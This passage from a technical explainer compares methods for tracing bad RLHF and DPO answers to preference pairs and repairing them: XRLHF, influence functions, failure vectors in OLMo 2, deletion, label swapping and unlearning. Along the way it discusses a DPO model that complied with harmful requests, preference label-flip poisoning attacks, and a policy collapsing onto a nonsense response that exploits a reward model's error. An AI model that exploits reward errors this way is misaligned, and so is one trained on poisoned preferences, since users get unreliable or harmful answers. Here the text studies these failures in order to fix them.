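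A search for the single nearest neighbour would return A or B, with a margin of 2 or 4, and neither would account for a reward of 3. The error can grow with distance, so a distant neighbour may explain very little. Decomposition alone can select pairs that are far from the answer. If there were also a pair D with the difference (−2, −2), half of C plus half of D would also equal (0.5, 0.5). XRLHF avoids this solution by trying the nearest pairs first.

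Liu and colleagues say that finding the set with the smallest total distance is NP-hard, and their shortcut algorithm does not always find it. Suppose the training data contained A, B, C and a pair E with the difference (0.8, 0.8). E is nearest to the answer, so the algorithm would add it first, then A and B. The only combination that works gives E a weight of zero, but E would stay in the set, and XRLHF would later unlearn it along with A and B.

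The stated complexity for one answer is O(N log N + Nd + N²d + N^3.5 + N^4.5), where N is the number of training pairs and d the number of features. The N^3.5 term comes from the projection in step 1, and the N^4.5 term from the repeated linear programs. With 44,800 pairs, N^4.5 is almost 10²¹, but only in the worst case does the set grow to include all the training data, and in practice the sets were small. Liu and colleagues leave for future work a version fast enough to correct an answer while the user waits.

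### What the search found

For the PPO-trained opt-1.3B model, the search selected 1,073 preference pairs, or 2.4% of the reward model's training data, for about 147 bad answers. (A later calculation in the paper uses 1,037.) That is about seven pairs per answer, or more if some answers share pairs. The other three combinations of model and dataset also averaged about seven.

Such small sets suggest that step 1 moved the answers. In two dimensions, a point inside a triangle is a combination of all three corners, while a point on an edge needs only two. The opt-1.3B model has 2,048 features, so a point inside the hull would generally need 2,049 pairs. The search selected fewer pairs than that for all the answers together. Unless Liu and colleagues reduced the number of features or accepted approximate matches, which they don't mention, practically all the bad answers must have been outside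 the hull.

For such an answer, the selected pairs reproduce the reward of the nearest point in the hull, which may differ from the answer's own reward. In the example, a response with features (0, 0) has a reward of 0. The nearest point in the hull is (0.5, 0.5), so XRLHF would return A and B, which account for a reward of 3 instead of 0. Liu and colleagues do not report how far their answers moved to reach the hull.

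Liu and colleagues show two of the pairs selected for the coffee-shop answer, which they chose as representative. In the pair about casual pants, the rejected response recommends jeans, khakis or workout pants, so the label trained the reward model to prefer leggings to khakis, which would have been a better choice for the interview. In the other pair, a user asks what to wear to an interview without paying for a stylist. The chosen response says that nice clothes the user already owns may do, but that a stylist might be better if those clothes are worn out. The rejected response recommends thrift stores. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mention of a stylist may have led the model to recommend something stylish.

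The connection to the first pair is plausible, but the connection to the second depends on little more than a similar word. A keyword search for questions about clothes would probably have found both pairs, so they are weak evidence that the algorithm finds causes.

### Does the reasoning behind XRLHF hold?

XRLHF assumes that if the policy generated an answer, the reward model must have scored it highly. But the KL penalty also keeps the policy close to the SFT model. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective gives each response a probability proportional to

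SFT probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the SFT model recommends leggings 90% of the time and a blazer 10%, the reward is 1 for leggings and 2 for the blazer, and β is 1. After RLHF training, the policy still recommends leggings 77% of the time, even though the blazer has the higher reward. This tendency comes from earlier training, not from the preference pairs.

Developers could check for this by using the trained reward model to compare the bad answer with a better one. Liu and colleagues don't report how that model scored the bad answers, which they picked using a different reward model.

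The claim that training gives every pair a high margin is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues prove that the likelihood of the training data rises whenever one margin rises and the others stay the same. But all the margins depend on the same model weights, so raising one can lower another. If three annotators compare the same two responses and one disagrees, the best fit is a margin of 0.69 for the majority's label and −0.69 for the other.

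Such conflicts are probably common. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, cite an estimate that 20–40% of preference data is noisy. A mislabelled pair is one of the causes XRLHF is supposed to find, but it may well have a low or negative margin if most of the data contradicts it. Calculating the margins of the selected pairs would take little compute and would show whether those pairs can explain a high reward.

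The most serious problem is that the Bradley–Terry loss determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against interpreting a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. XRLHF nevertheless compares the features of a single response with differences between two responses.

In the example, suppose the network adds (2.5, 2.5) to the features of every response to the coffee-shop prompt. Each response gains 15 points of reward, so the reward model's preferences stay the same. The differences for A, B and C don't change either. But the features of the leggings answer are now (3, 3), which equals C's difference, so XRLHF would select C alone instead of A and B. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses the same way can therefore lead to completely different explanations of the same answer.

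One possible defence is that a real reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't shift its features freely for each one. Its scores may then be roughly comparable across prompts, but the loss doesn't guarantee this, so it needs testing. It would be safer to subtract the features of another answer to the same prompt, such as the SFT model's, so that any shift common to both cancels out. Liu and colleagues already subtract the SFT answer's score when they set the threshold for bad answers, but not in the search. With this change, the selected pairs would explain why the reward model scored one answer above the other, and the result would depend on which answer the developer chose for comparison.

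Their evidence that the explanations are correct is indirect. After they unlearned the selected pairs and retrained the policy, its answers to most of the target prompts improved. But they also trained the policy further on those same prompts, which might have improved the answers regardless of which pairs they unlearned. They did not repeat the repair with the same number of random pairs, or with other pairs about the same subjects. The improvement is therefore better evidence that the whole procedure works than that the search found the right pairs.

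### Influence functions for reward models

An influence function estimates how a model would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, apply this to reward models. They start with a validation set, a small collection of preference pairs with labels they trust. For each training pair d, they estimate

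influence(d) = −∇L(validation set)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

Here ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of the loss on the training pair, and ∇L is the gradient of the total loss on the validation set. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters move in each direction. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would increase the validation loss, so the pair is harmful as judged on the validation set.

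The calculation is easy for a reward model with a single weight, which rewards length. Suppose every training pair compares two responses that differ in length by one unit, and half of the labels favour the longer one. The best weight is then 0, every label has a probability of 0.5, and H is 0.25. A training pair that favours the longer response has a gradient of −0.5, and a validation pair that favours the shorter one has a gradient of +0.5. The influence is

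−0.5 × (1 / 0.25) × (−0.5) = +1

Removing this pair from a training set of n pairs would lower the validation loss by about 1/n. A training pair whose preferred response is the shorter one has an influence of −1, so removing it would raise the loss by the same amount.

Real reward models are too large for this calculation. Min and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B by training about 42 million added weights, and its Hessian would have almost 2 × 10¹⁵ entries. They used an approximation called DataInf:

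H⁻¹ ≈ (1 / nλ) × Σ (I − v vᵀ / (λ + vᵀv))

The sum runs over the n training pairs, v is each pair's gradient, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. DataInf computes a simple inverse for each pair and averages the results, whereas the exact method averages first and then inverts. The two results can differ considerably. For a model with one weight, λ = 0.1 and two pairs with squared gradients of 0.1 and 0.9, averaging first gives 1 / 0.6 = 1.67, while averaging the inverses gives (5 + 1) / 2 = 3.

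DataInf needs only dot products between gradients, so Min and colleagues could compress the gradients in a way that roughly preserves those products. They shuffled each gradient's entries, flipped some signs at random and added the entries up in groups, which reduced its size from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression cut the running time from 28.8 hours to 11.1.

### Can influence functions find wrong labels?

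Min and colleagues took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. Their validation set contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was shorter. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher influence score than a randomly chosen unflipped pair 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance). In a similar test with labels that favoured flattery, the AUC was 0.71. Two methods based on distances between activations reached only 0.53 to 0.58.

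An AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the flipped pairs (787) would also flag about 4,700 unflipped pairs, so only about one in seven flagged pairs would be a planted error.

Some of the other flagged pairs may have had wrong labels from the start. When Min and colleagues applied the length test to the original data, with no planted errors, human annotators disagreed with 47 of the labels on the 100 pairs with the most harmful scores, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. In the flattery test, the figures were 55 and 33. The annotators did not know the original labels, but two of the four had co-written the paper. This is good evidence that reviewers can use influence scores to find doubtful labels in real data.

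Influence functions find training pairs that conflict with the validation set, whether or not its standard is a good one, so the result depends heavily on that set. When Min and colleagues used validation pairs in which the preferred response was the longer one, the AUC fell to 0.20, meaning the ranking was mostly backwards. With short preferred responses from a different dataset, it was 0.62. About 50 well-chosen pairs were enough for good results, so the choice of pairs matters more than their number.

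Min and colleagues also flipped the labels with the most harmful scores and retrained the reward model. When they flipped as many labels as they had planted, the model's accuracy rose from 49.9% to 59.4% on validation pairs that favoured shorter responses, and fell from 44.9% to 40.8% on pairs that favoured longer ones. Both changes went in the expected direction, but even the reward model trained on the original labels was right on only about 49% of all validation pairs, no better than guessing.

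Fein and Aranguiz-Dias tested removal directly, using a more careful approximation of the Hessian. They trained a one-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, then removed the 10% of pairs scored most harmful and retrained it. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Removing the 30% scored most helpful reduced accuracy to about 56%, close to chance. The scores therefore gave some information about how the pairs affected accuracy, but the evidence was weaker for harmful pairs, which a repair needs to find.

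### What each method needs and can show

To explain the leggings answer with an influence function, a developer could use a validation pair in which a blazer answer is preferred to the leggings answer. Any constant added to both answers' scores cancels out, so this approach avoids XRLHF's most serious problem. However, it requires someone to write the better answer, while XRLHF requires only the bad one.

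| | XRLHF | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Input besides the training data | A bad answer | Preference pairs with trusted labels |
| Computation | Features, distances and linear programs | Gradients and an approximate inverse Hessian |
| Pairs it selects | Those whose differences resemble the answer's features | Those whose labels conflict with the trusted ones |
| Evidence | Two examples, and better answers after the whole repair | Planted errors, human checks and some retraining |

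The two methods also treat margins differently. XRLHF assumes that the responsible pairs have high margins. An influence function multiplies each pair's gradient by one minus the probability of its label. This factor is 0.12 for A, 0.02 for B and almost zero for C, so a pair that the reward model already fits well tends to have little influence, even if it had a large effect early in training. The inverse Hessian can make up for this when few other pairs affect the same weights.

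Experiments have given conflicting results about which approach works better. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 250 examples, 20 of which were harmful. The model then complied with 90% of harmful requests, compared with less than 1% after training on harmless examples alone, so the harmful examples were clearly the cause. DataInf ranked a harmful example first for 7.3% of the harmful answers, while a simple comparison of activations did so for 97.7%. The researchers attribute DataInf's low score to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and the possibility that a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

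Min and colleagues found the opposite, probably because they were looking for something else. Instructions for one crime resemble instructions for another, so comparing activations works well for finding them. Flipping a label doesn't change the text of either response, so similarity of subject is little evidence of whether the label is right. XRLHF also searches by similarity, but the label affects its search because flipping it reverses the pair's difference.

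The disagreement extends beyond these two experiments. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well about which examples mattered, but gradient-based methods agreed little with activation-based ones. Other researchers have adapted both kinds to preference pairs. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares a version of LESS adapted this way, which is gradient-based, with an activation-based search.

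A list of harmful pairs may not apply to another model either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, found that a pair can help one model and harm another. They also found that training on the pairs scored as most helpful overfitted the model to a narrow part of the data, while pairs with middling scores worked best. Scoring 5,000 pairs for a one-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one H100 GPU.

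XRLHF selects so few pairs that a direct test would at least be practical. A developer could remove the seven or so pairs selected for the leggings answer, retrain the reward model and compare its scores for leggings and a blazer. Repeating this with the same number of random pairs would show how much the scores vary anyway. If leggings scored equally well in both cases, either the selected pairs were not the cause, or the reward model had learned the same preference from other pairs.

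## Is it better to delete, relabel or unlearn the data behind a failure?

A developer who has found the preference pairs behind a bad answer can retrain without them, retrain with their chosen and rejected responses swapped, or add new pairs that teach the right preference. The developer can also keep the finished reward model and train it further to unlearn the pairs, as XRLHF does.

The best choice depends on why each pair did harm. The pair about selling on Amazon is mislabeled, while the pair about casual pants is labeled correctly but misled the model about the coffee-shop interview.

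| Option | Training it needs | Effect on the Amazon pair | Effect on the casual-pants pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Reward model and policy again | Removes a mistake | Removes good advice about casual clothes |
| Swap | Reward model and policy again | Corrects the mistake | Teaches that khakis beat leggings for casual wear |
| Add corrective pairs | Further training on the new pairs | Outweighs the mistake | Keeps the advice and adds an exception for interviews |
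| Unlearn | Further training on the selected pairs | Weakens the mistake, then reverses it | Weakens the advice, then reverses it |

The policy also needs further training on the altered reward after either of the last two methods. Only corrective pairs can teach the model that leggings suit one occasion and not the other, but someone has to write those pairs.

### Deleting and swapping in OLMo 2

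In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri tested deletion and swapping by rerunning a model's entire preference training each time. They used OLMo 2 7B because its developer, the research institute Ai2, has released the model's training data and intermediate versions.

OLMo 2 learned its preferences through DPO, which has no separate reward model. The policy supplies the score itself:

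score(x, y) = β × ln(policy's probability of y / SFT model's probability of y)

Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the difference between the chosen and rejected scores. If the chosen response is twice as likely under the policy as under the SFT model, and the rejected one half as likely, the difference is β × (0.69 + 0.69). With β at 0.1, this is 0.14, which gives the label a Bradley–Terry probability of 0.53. Changing a preference pair therefore affects the language model directly, and retraining takes one stage instead of two.

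The DPO data contained 378,341 pairs. A pool of 20 language models supplied the responses, and GPT-4o, rather than human annotators, graded them. The highest-graded response to each prompt became the chosen one, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one.

After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests that the SFT model had refused. Xiao and Aranguri traced this failure as follows:

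1. They collected 150 prompts that the SFT model refused and the DPO model sometimes complied with.
2. They ran a harmful answer and a refusal to each prompt through the SFT model, averaged the activations in one layer over each response, and subtracted the refusal's average from the harmful answer's. The mean of these 150 differences is the failure vector.
3. For every training pair, they subtracted the rejected response's average activation from the chosen response's in the same way.
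4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between their difference and the failure vector.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. If the failure vector were (3, 4), a pair whose difference is (6, 8) would score 1, and the same pair with its label swapped would score −1. A pair whose difference is (4, −3) would score 0. A high score means the pair trains the model in the direction of the failure.

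Each vector is the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so anything the answers share cancels out. This avoids the most serious problem with XRLHF's search. Xiao and Aranguri also checked that the failure vector affects behaviour. When they added it to the SFT model's activations, the share of harmful answers to prompts like the failing ones rose from 0% to 29%.

They compared this ranking with two others. The first used the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings for the two responses in each pair. The second used LESS, a gradient-based method that Xia and colleagues designed for choosing instruction-tuning data. The version for DPO trains a small adapter on 5% of the pairs and saves several checkpoints. At each checkpoint, it computes the gradient of every pair's loss with respect to the adapter's weights, rescales it as the Adam optimiser would, and compresses it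 to 8,192 numbers. It then compares these gradients with those of 150 invented pairs in which the harmful answer is the chosen one. A training pair scores highly if training on it would change the adapter in a similar way to training on the invented pairs. Unlike an influence function, LESS doesn't need the inverse Hessian.

For each ranking, Xiao and Aranguri deleted or swapped the top 3,000, 12,000 or 30,000 pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT model. They then sampled 100 answers to each of 120 test prompts. They used GPT-5-mini to judge which answers were harmful, and its judgments matched a human annotator's on 90.6% of a sample of 500. With the original data, 7.63% of answers were harmful. The table shows the percentage after each change.

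| Ranking | Delete 3,000 | Delete 12,000 | Delete 30,000 | Swap 3,000 | Swap 12,000 | Swap 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Failure vector | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |

Deleting the 30,000 pairs closest to the failure vector cut harmful answers by 63%, and swapping their labels cut them by 78%. Deleting random pairs made little difference, so the ranking did find pairs that contributed to the failure. The XRLHF experiments lack this kind of control.

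The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. The 95% intervals are about half a point or less on either side, but they account only for the choice of test prompts. Deleting 12,000 random pairs gave 8.18% and deleting 30,000 gave 6.67%, a larger gap than those intervals can explain. Two training runs can evidently differ by a point or more even when the deleted pairs are chosen at random, so the table doesn't show whether LESS or the failure vector is better at 12,000 deletions.

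It is also hard to explain why swapping the labels of the top 3,000 or 12,000 pairs, ranked by failure vector, worked less well than deleting those pairs. Swapping should have a larger effect, because it removes a pair's push in the wrong direction and adds one in the right direction. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that the model needs a minimum number of correctly labelled pairs to overcome the noise, but deletion adds none and still did better.

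Ranking the whole dataset with the failure vector took 12 hours on an H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost $320, and the toxicity ratings cost $500. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which required sampling 3.2 million answers and scoring them with an AI judge. The failure vector and LESS both used these prompts, but the toxicity ratings did not need them, so the failure vector may not be the cheapest method for a single repair. Every change to the data also required a new DPO run.

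### What random swapping reveals

Swapping 30,000 pairs lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while deleting them made little difference. The unmodified DPO model scored 72.5%. The models trained after deletion scored between 71.8% and 72.9%, and those trained after swapping scored between 68.2% and 69.4%, including 68.5% for the model with 30,000 random swaps.

Random swaps did as much damage as targeted ones, so the loss comes from reversing so many labels, not from anything special about the traced pairs. If most of the traced labels had been wrong, swapping them should have made the data cleaner and hurt mathematics less than random swaps did. One possible explanation is that many of the 30,000 labels were right. The similarity scores form a bell-shaped distribution around zero, so the top 8% probably includes many pairs only weakly connected to the failure. Another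 possible explanation is that reversing a label also teaches the model to prefer a response that was worse written or less thorough, whatever its subject.

Xiao and Aranguri found that in the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response consistently complied and the rejected one refused, which they interpret as mislabelling. But according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, some of these pairs involve crude comedy, and people may disagree about whether refusing is better. Annotators could check a random sample of all 30,000 pairs to estimate how many labels are wrong.

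Random swapping also reduced harmful answers, from 7.63% to 4.96%, probably by weakening DPO as a whole. Reversing 8% of the labels cancels the effect of roughly another 8%, which leaves about 84% of the training signal. The SFT model almost never complied with these requests and scored 53.8% on GSM8K, so weaker preference training would lower both the rate of harmful answers and the mathematics score. After random swapping, the model kept 79% of DPO's gain in mathematics. On XSTest, which measures refusals of safe requests, the refusal rate fell from 14.4% before DPO to 6.8% after it, but only to 10.8% with random swaps. Scores for following instructions did not move back towards the SFT model's, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

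Part of the benefit of swapping therefore did not come from finding the right pairs. Targeted swaps led to 67% fewer harmful answers than random swaps, and targeted deletions led to 57% fewer than random deletions. Swapping still did better by this comparison, but deletion did not measurably harm mathematics or instruction following. Deletion seems safer for a repair that has to leave other answers alone, unless someone has checked the labels.

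Xiao and Aranguri also tried deleting data by its source. They found the four language models whose chosen responses were most overrepresented among the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of them. When they ranked pairs with a variant of the failure vector that takes the best match among the 150 separate differences, harmful answers fell to 1.17% and the GSM8K score was 74.2%. This was the largest reduction in the study, but the four models had written the chosen response in almost a quarter of the dataset. The study had no control that removed four other models, so it is unclear how much the choice of models mattered. Each ranking picked a different set of four, and removing any of these sets reduced harmful answers to 3.3% or less.

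### When deletion makes no difference

Deletion can only remove what the deleted data taught. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven habits from a version of OLMo 3 7B, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 demonstration answers and used AI judges, influence functions and activation-based methods to rank the answers by their likely contribution to each habit. They then deleted the top 10% or 25% and fine-tuned the model again. For almost every habit, deleting the top-ranked answers worked no better than deleting random ones.

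Fewer than 0.2% of the examples combined the word "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Deleting the top 10% should easily have removed them, but the model validated users' feelings as often as before. Most of the habits also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model only on programming problems. They suspect that the model had already learned these habits in earlier training, as part of acting like an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out.

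Refusing harmful requests was the exception. Deleting the traced examples reduced refusals, and adding such examples to the programming data brought the refusals back. This fits the OLMo 2 result, because that failure also involved refusals.

The ranking methods did work when Rosser and Lee put the cause of the failure in the training data themselves. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of the resulting model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Deleting 6,000 examples at random reduced this to 13.9%, deleting the 6,000 chosen by an influence function reduced it to 12.2%, and deleting the 6,000 chosen by an AI judge reduced it to zero. So bad rankings alone probably don't explain the failures on the other habits.

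These experiments used demonstration answers and a small, low-compute version of the usual fine-tuning, so their results may not carry over to preference pairs. Some evidence suggests that the effects of preference pairs are easier to trace. Sun, Conmy and Engels used the pairs' activation differences to predict, without training the model, how DPO would change the values OLMo 3 expresses (*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*). Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

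The leggings answer could belong to either kind of failure. If the model recommends casual clothes because of the pair about pants and a few others like it, deleting those pairs should help. If it learned to do so from millions of web pages about fashion, deleting preference pairs would change little. A developer can test this by comparing the effect of deleting those pairs with the effect of deleting random pairs on the same subject. Ai2 used a similar control when it made OLMo 3 unlearn the literary documents that seemed most important for its social reasoning. The model's score on a social reasoning test fell further than it did with random documents from the same category.

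Deletion may also fail because the ranking is poor. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared deleting pairs by influence, by plain gradient similarity and at random. When they removed the 10% of pairs ranked most harmful, gradient similarity did about as well as random deletion, while influence functions did somewhat better. They suggest that the Hessian helps distinguish a pair that strongly contradicts the rest of the data from one that is merely unhelpful.

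### Lowering the weight of suspect pairs

Developers can also reduce a preference pair's weight in training instead of removing it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes two defences for DPO against an attacker who swaps labels. One removes the pairs whose labels would do the most damage if swapped, and the other keeps those pairs but gives them less weight. Both select pairs by their potential effect, so they can also remove or down-weight influential pairs with correct labels.

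A developer can also train on a mixture of the two labels. In the simplest version, the reversed label gets a weight w and the original label gets 1 − w. If p is the probability the model assigns to the original label, the pair widens the score difference with a strength of

1 − w − p

When w is 0, this is ordinary training, and when w is 1, it is a full swap. When w is 0.5, training stops once the two responses have equal scores.

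*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests a related method that gives more weight to the reversed label when a pair looks unreliable. The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 19,852 training pairs, with 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels swapped at random. The resulting policies had win rates of 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% against a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels.

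Perfect detection of the swapped labels would only restore the original data, which should give a win rate of about 50%. The method must also improve training in some other way, perhaps by reducing the influence of labels that were doubtful from the start. A reward model scored the answers, so the gain may partly reflect that model's biases. Random errors are also easier to detect than the errors a repair must fix, because the correct labels around them contradict them. The casual-pants pair, for example, would probably look perfectly reliable.

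### Adding corrective pairs

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) repaired reward models by adding data. They studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature and had three people choose the better response in each of 100 pairs. On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

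The training data was part of the cause. When only one of two responses was a list, annotators preferred the list 65.5% of the time. Many of these judgements may have been correct, so deleting or reversing them could have removed useful information.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing examples. They selected preference pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected response to add the feature, for example by filling a plain explanation with technical terms. They paired each rewrite with the original chosen response, which remained the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for two of the features they mixed in some ordinary conversations.

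Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the results varied greatly by feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the change in disagreement.

| Feature | Change in how often the model preferred it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
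| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The two increases may be noise, but Bharadwaj and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Before the repair, the reward models' preference for lists was about as strong as people's, and their preference for agreement with the user was slightly weaker. The corrective pairs weakened both preferences, moving them further from people's. A developer should therefore measure a bias before correcting it.

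Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer the better response, hardly changed. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, the average fell by about 0.9%. But RewardBench is a coarse test, and they did not train a language model against the repaired reward models, so the effect on actual answers is unknown.

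The design of the pairs may also have limited the benefit. The chosen response had already been preferred to the plain version of the rejected one, so a reward model could often rank the new pair correctly without learning anything about jargon. Pairing the plain response with its jargon-filled version would better isolate the effect of jargon.

For the coffee-shop failure, a corrective pair would label a blazer as preferred over leggings for the interview. Keeping the pair about casual pants would train the reward model to take the occasion into account. A single new pair would probably have little effect, but many pairs about interviews could make the model recommend blazers too widely, so the new data should include some casual occasions.

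### Unlearning pairs from the reward model

XRLHF changes the reward model without retraining it from the start. After its search has selected the pairs, Liu and colleagues train the reward model on them in reverse, which they call a negative gradient. Normal training raises the log-likelihood L of the labels, and unlearning lowers it:

new weights = old weights − α × ∇L(selected pairs)

where α is the learning rate. They reason that training built the reward model by adding the gradients of these pairs, so subtracting gradients removes their contribution.

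However, the subtraction does not retrace the steps of the original training. Early in training, when the two responses have similar scores, a pair's push on the scores is about 0.5. Once the margin has reached 2, the push is 0.12, and unlearning starts from there. The table compares the push on a pair's margin under ordinary training, training on the swapped label, and unlearning.

| Current margin | Ordinary training | Swapped label | Unlearning |
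|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.12 | −0.88 | −0.12 |
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| −2 | +0.88 | −0.12 | −0.88 |

Training on a swapped label slows down as the reward model's scores come to match that label. Unlearning speeds up instead, from 0.12 to 0.50 to 0.88, and nothing in the formula stops it when the margin reaches zero. If it continues, the reward model learns the opposite preference rather than just forgetting the original one. For the pair about casual pants, it would score khakis above leggings even for the user who asked about casual clothes.

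Suppose that each step lowers a pair's margin by the amount of the push. A margin that starts at 2 takes nine steps to fall to 0.03, but only four more to reach −2.7. A margin that starts at 4 falls only to about 3.7 in those 13 steps. Unlearning therefore changes the high-margin pairs most slowly, and these are the pairs that XRLHF identifies as the cause of bad answers. By the time unlearning has weakened them, it may have strongly reversed others. In a real reward model the pairs share weights, so their margins would not move independently, but the imbalance would probably remain.

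The number of steps therefore matters a lot, but Liu and colleagues give no rule for when to stop. The goal should be the margin that the pair would have had if it had not been in the training data, which is not necessarily zero. If the reward model had never seen the pair about pants, it might still have preferred leggings because of other pairs about comfortable clothes. A developer could estimate that margin from similar pairs that the reward model has never seen, and stop when the selected pairs have comparable margins.

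Liu and colleagues give two reasons for not deleting the pairs and repeating RLHF. Retraining takes a lot of compute, whereas unlearning uses only the few selected pairs. Also, a pair that misleads the model on one prompt may help it on others, as the pair about pants does.

The second reason is a good objection to retraining the whole policy on the reduced data. But it doesn't favour unlearning over deletion for the reward model, because unlearning also weakens the pair's effect on every prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the unlearned reward model may be worse on other prompts. XRLHF is meant to protect the other answers at the next stage, by using the altered reward only on the target prompts and penalising changes elsewhere. That protection would work equally well with a reward model retrained without the pairs. Retraining would take more than 40 times as much data per pass as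 unlearning, but it is practical for models of this size, and the developer would not have to guess when to stop.

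## How can the failing prompts be retrained while the others are held in place?

Unlearning changes the reward model, but users talk to the policy, which still recommends leggings for the interview. The last stage of XRLHF therefore uses the altered reward model to train the policy on the target prompts, and penalises changes to its answers on the protected prompts.

### The XRLHF objective

Liu and colleagues start from the original policy and maximise

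expected r_u(x, y) on target prompts − β̄ × average KL(π ‖ π₀) on protected prompts

Here r_u is the unlearned reward model, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the original policy, and β̄ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π₀. Ordinary RLHF applies the reward and the penalty to the same prompts, so the penalty works directly against the reward, whereas XRLHF applies them to different prompts. XRLHF also measures divergence from the RLHF-trained policy instead of the SFT model, so the penalty preserves what RLHF added.

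The equation implies a training step of this form:

1. The current policy writes responses to some target prompts, and the unlearned reward model scores them.
2. PPO or ReMax turns the scores into an update that makes the better responses more likely.
3. The current policy also writes responses to some protected prompts. The average difference between their log-probabilities under the current and the original policy estimates the KL divergence.
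4. The optimiser changes the weights to raise the reward minus β̄ times that divergence.

Suppose an update would raise the average reward on the target prompts from 1.0 to 1.3 and produce a divergence of 0.05 on the protected ones. The update improves the objective if β̄ is below 0.3 / 0.05 = 6. Liu and colleagues do not state the value of β̄ they used.

At the first step, the policy is identical to π₀, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and the penalty has no effect until the protected answers have changed. For a small change Δ in the weights, the divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each direction of change affects the protected answers. Doubling a small change therefore roughly quadruples the penalty.

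### What if every prompt had its own weights?

If a model used a separate set of weights for each prompt, only the penalty would apply on a protected prompt. The penalty is lowest when the answer stays the same, so no protected answer would change, however small β̄ was.

On a target prompt, only the reward would apply, so the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

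If a question has one best answer, it may be fine for the model to give that answer every time. But the highest-scoring of all possible responses may exploit an error in the reward model. In the example below, a nonsensical response scores slightly higher than the blazer, though the original policy would write it only one time in a million. The last column shows the best policy with an added KL penalty of weight 0.5 on the target prompt.

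| Response | Reward | Original policy | Best policy, reward only | Best policy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leggings | 1.0 | 50% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Jeans | 1.2 | 30% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Blazer | 2.0 | 20% | 0% | 60.9% |
| Nonsense | 2.1 | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.0004% |

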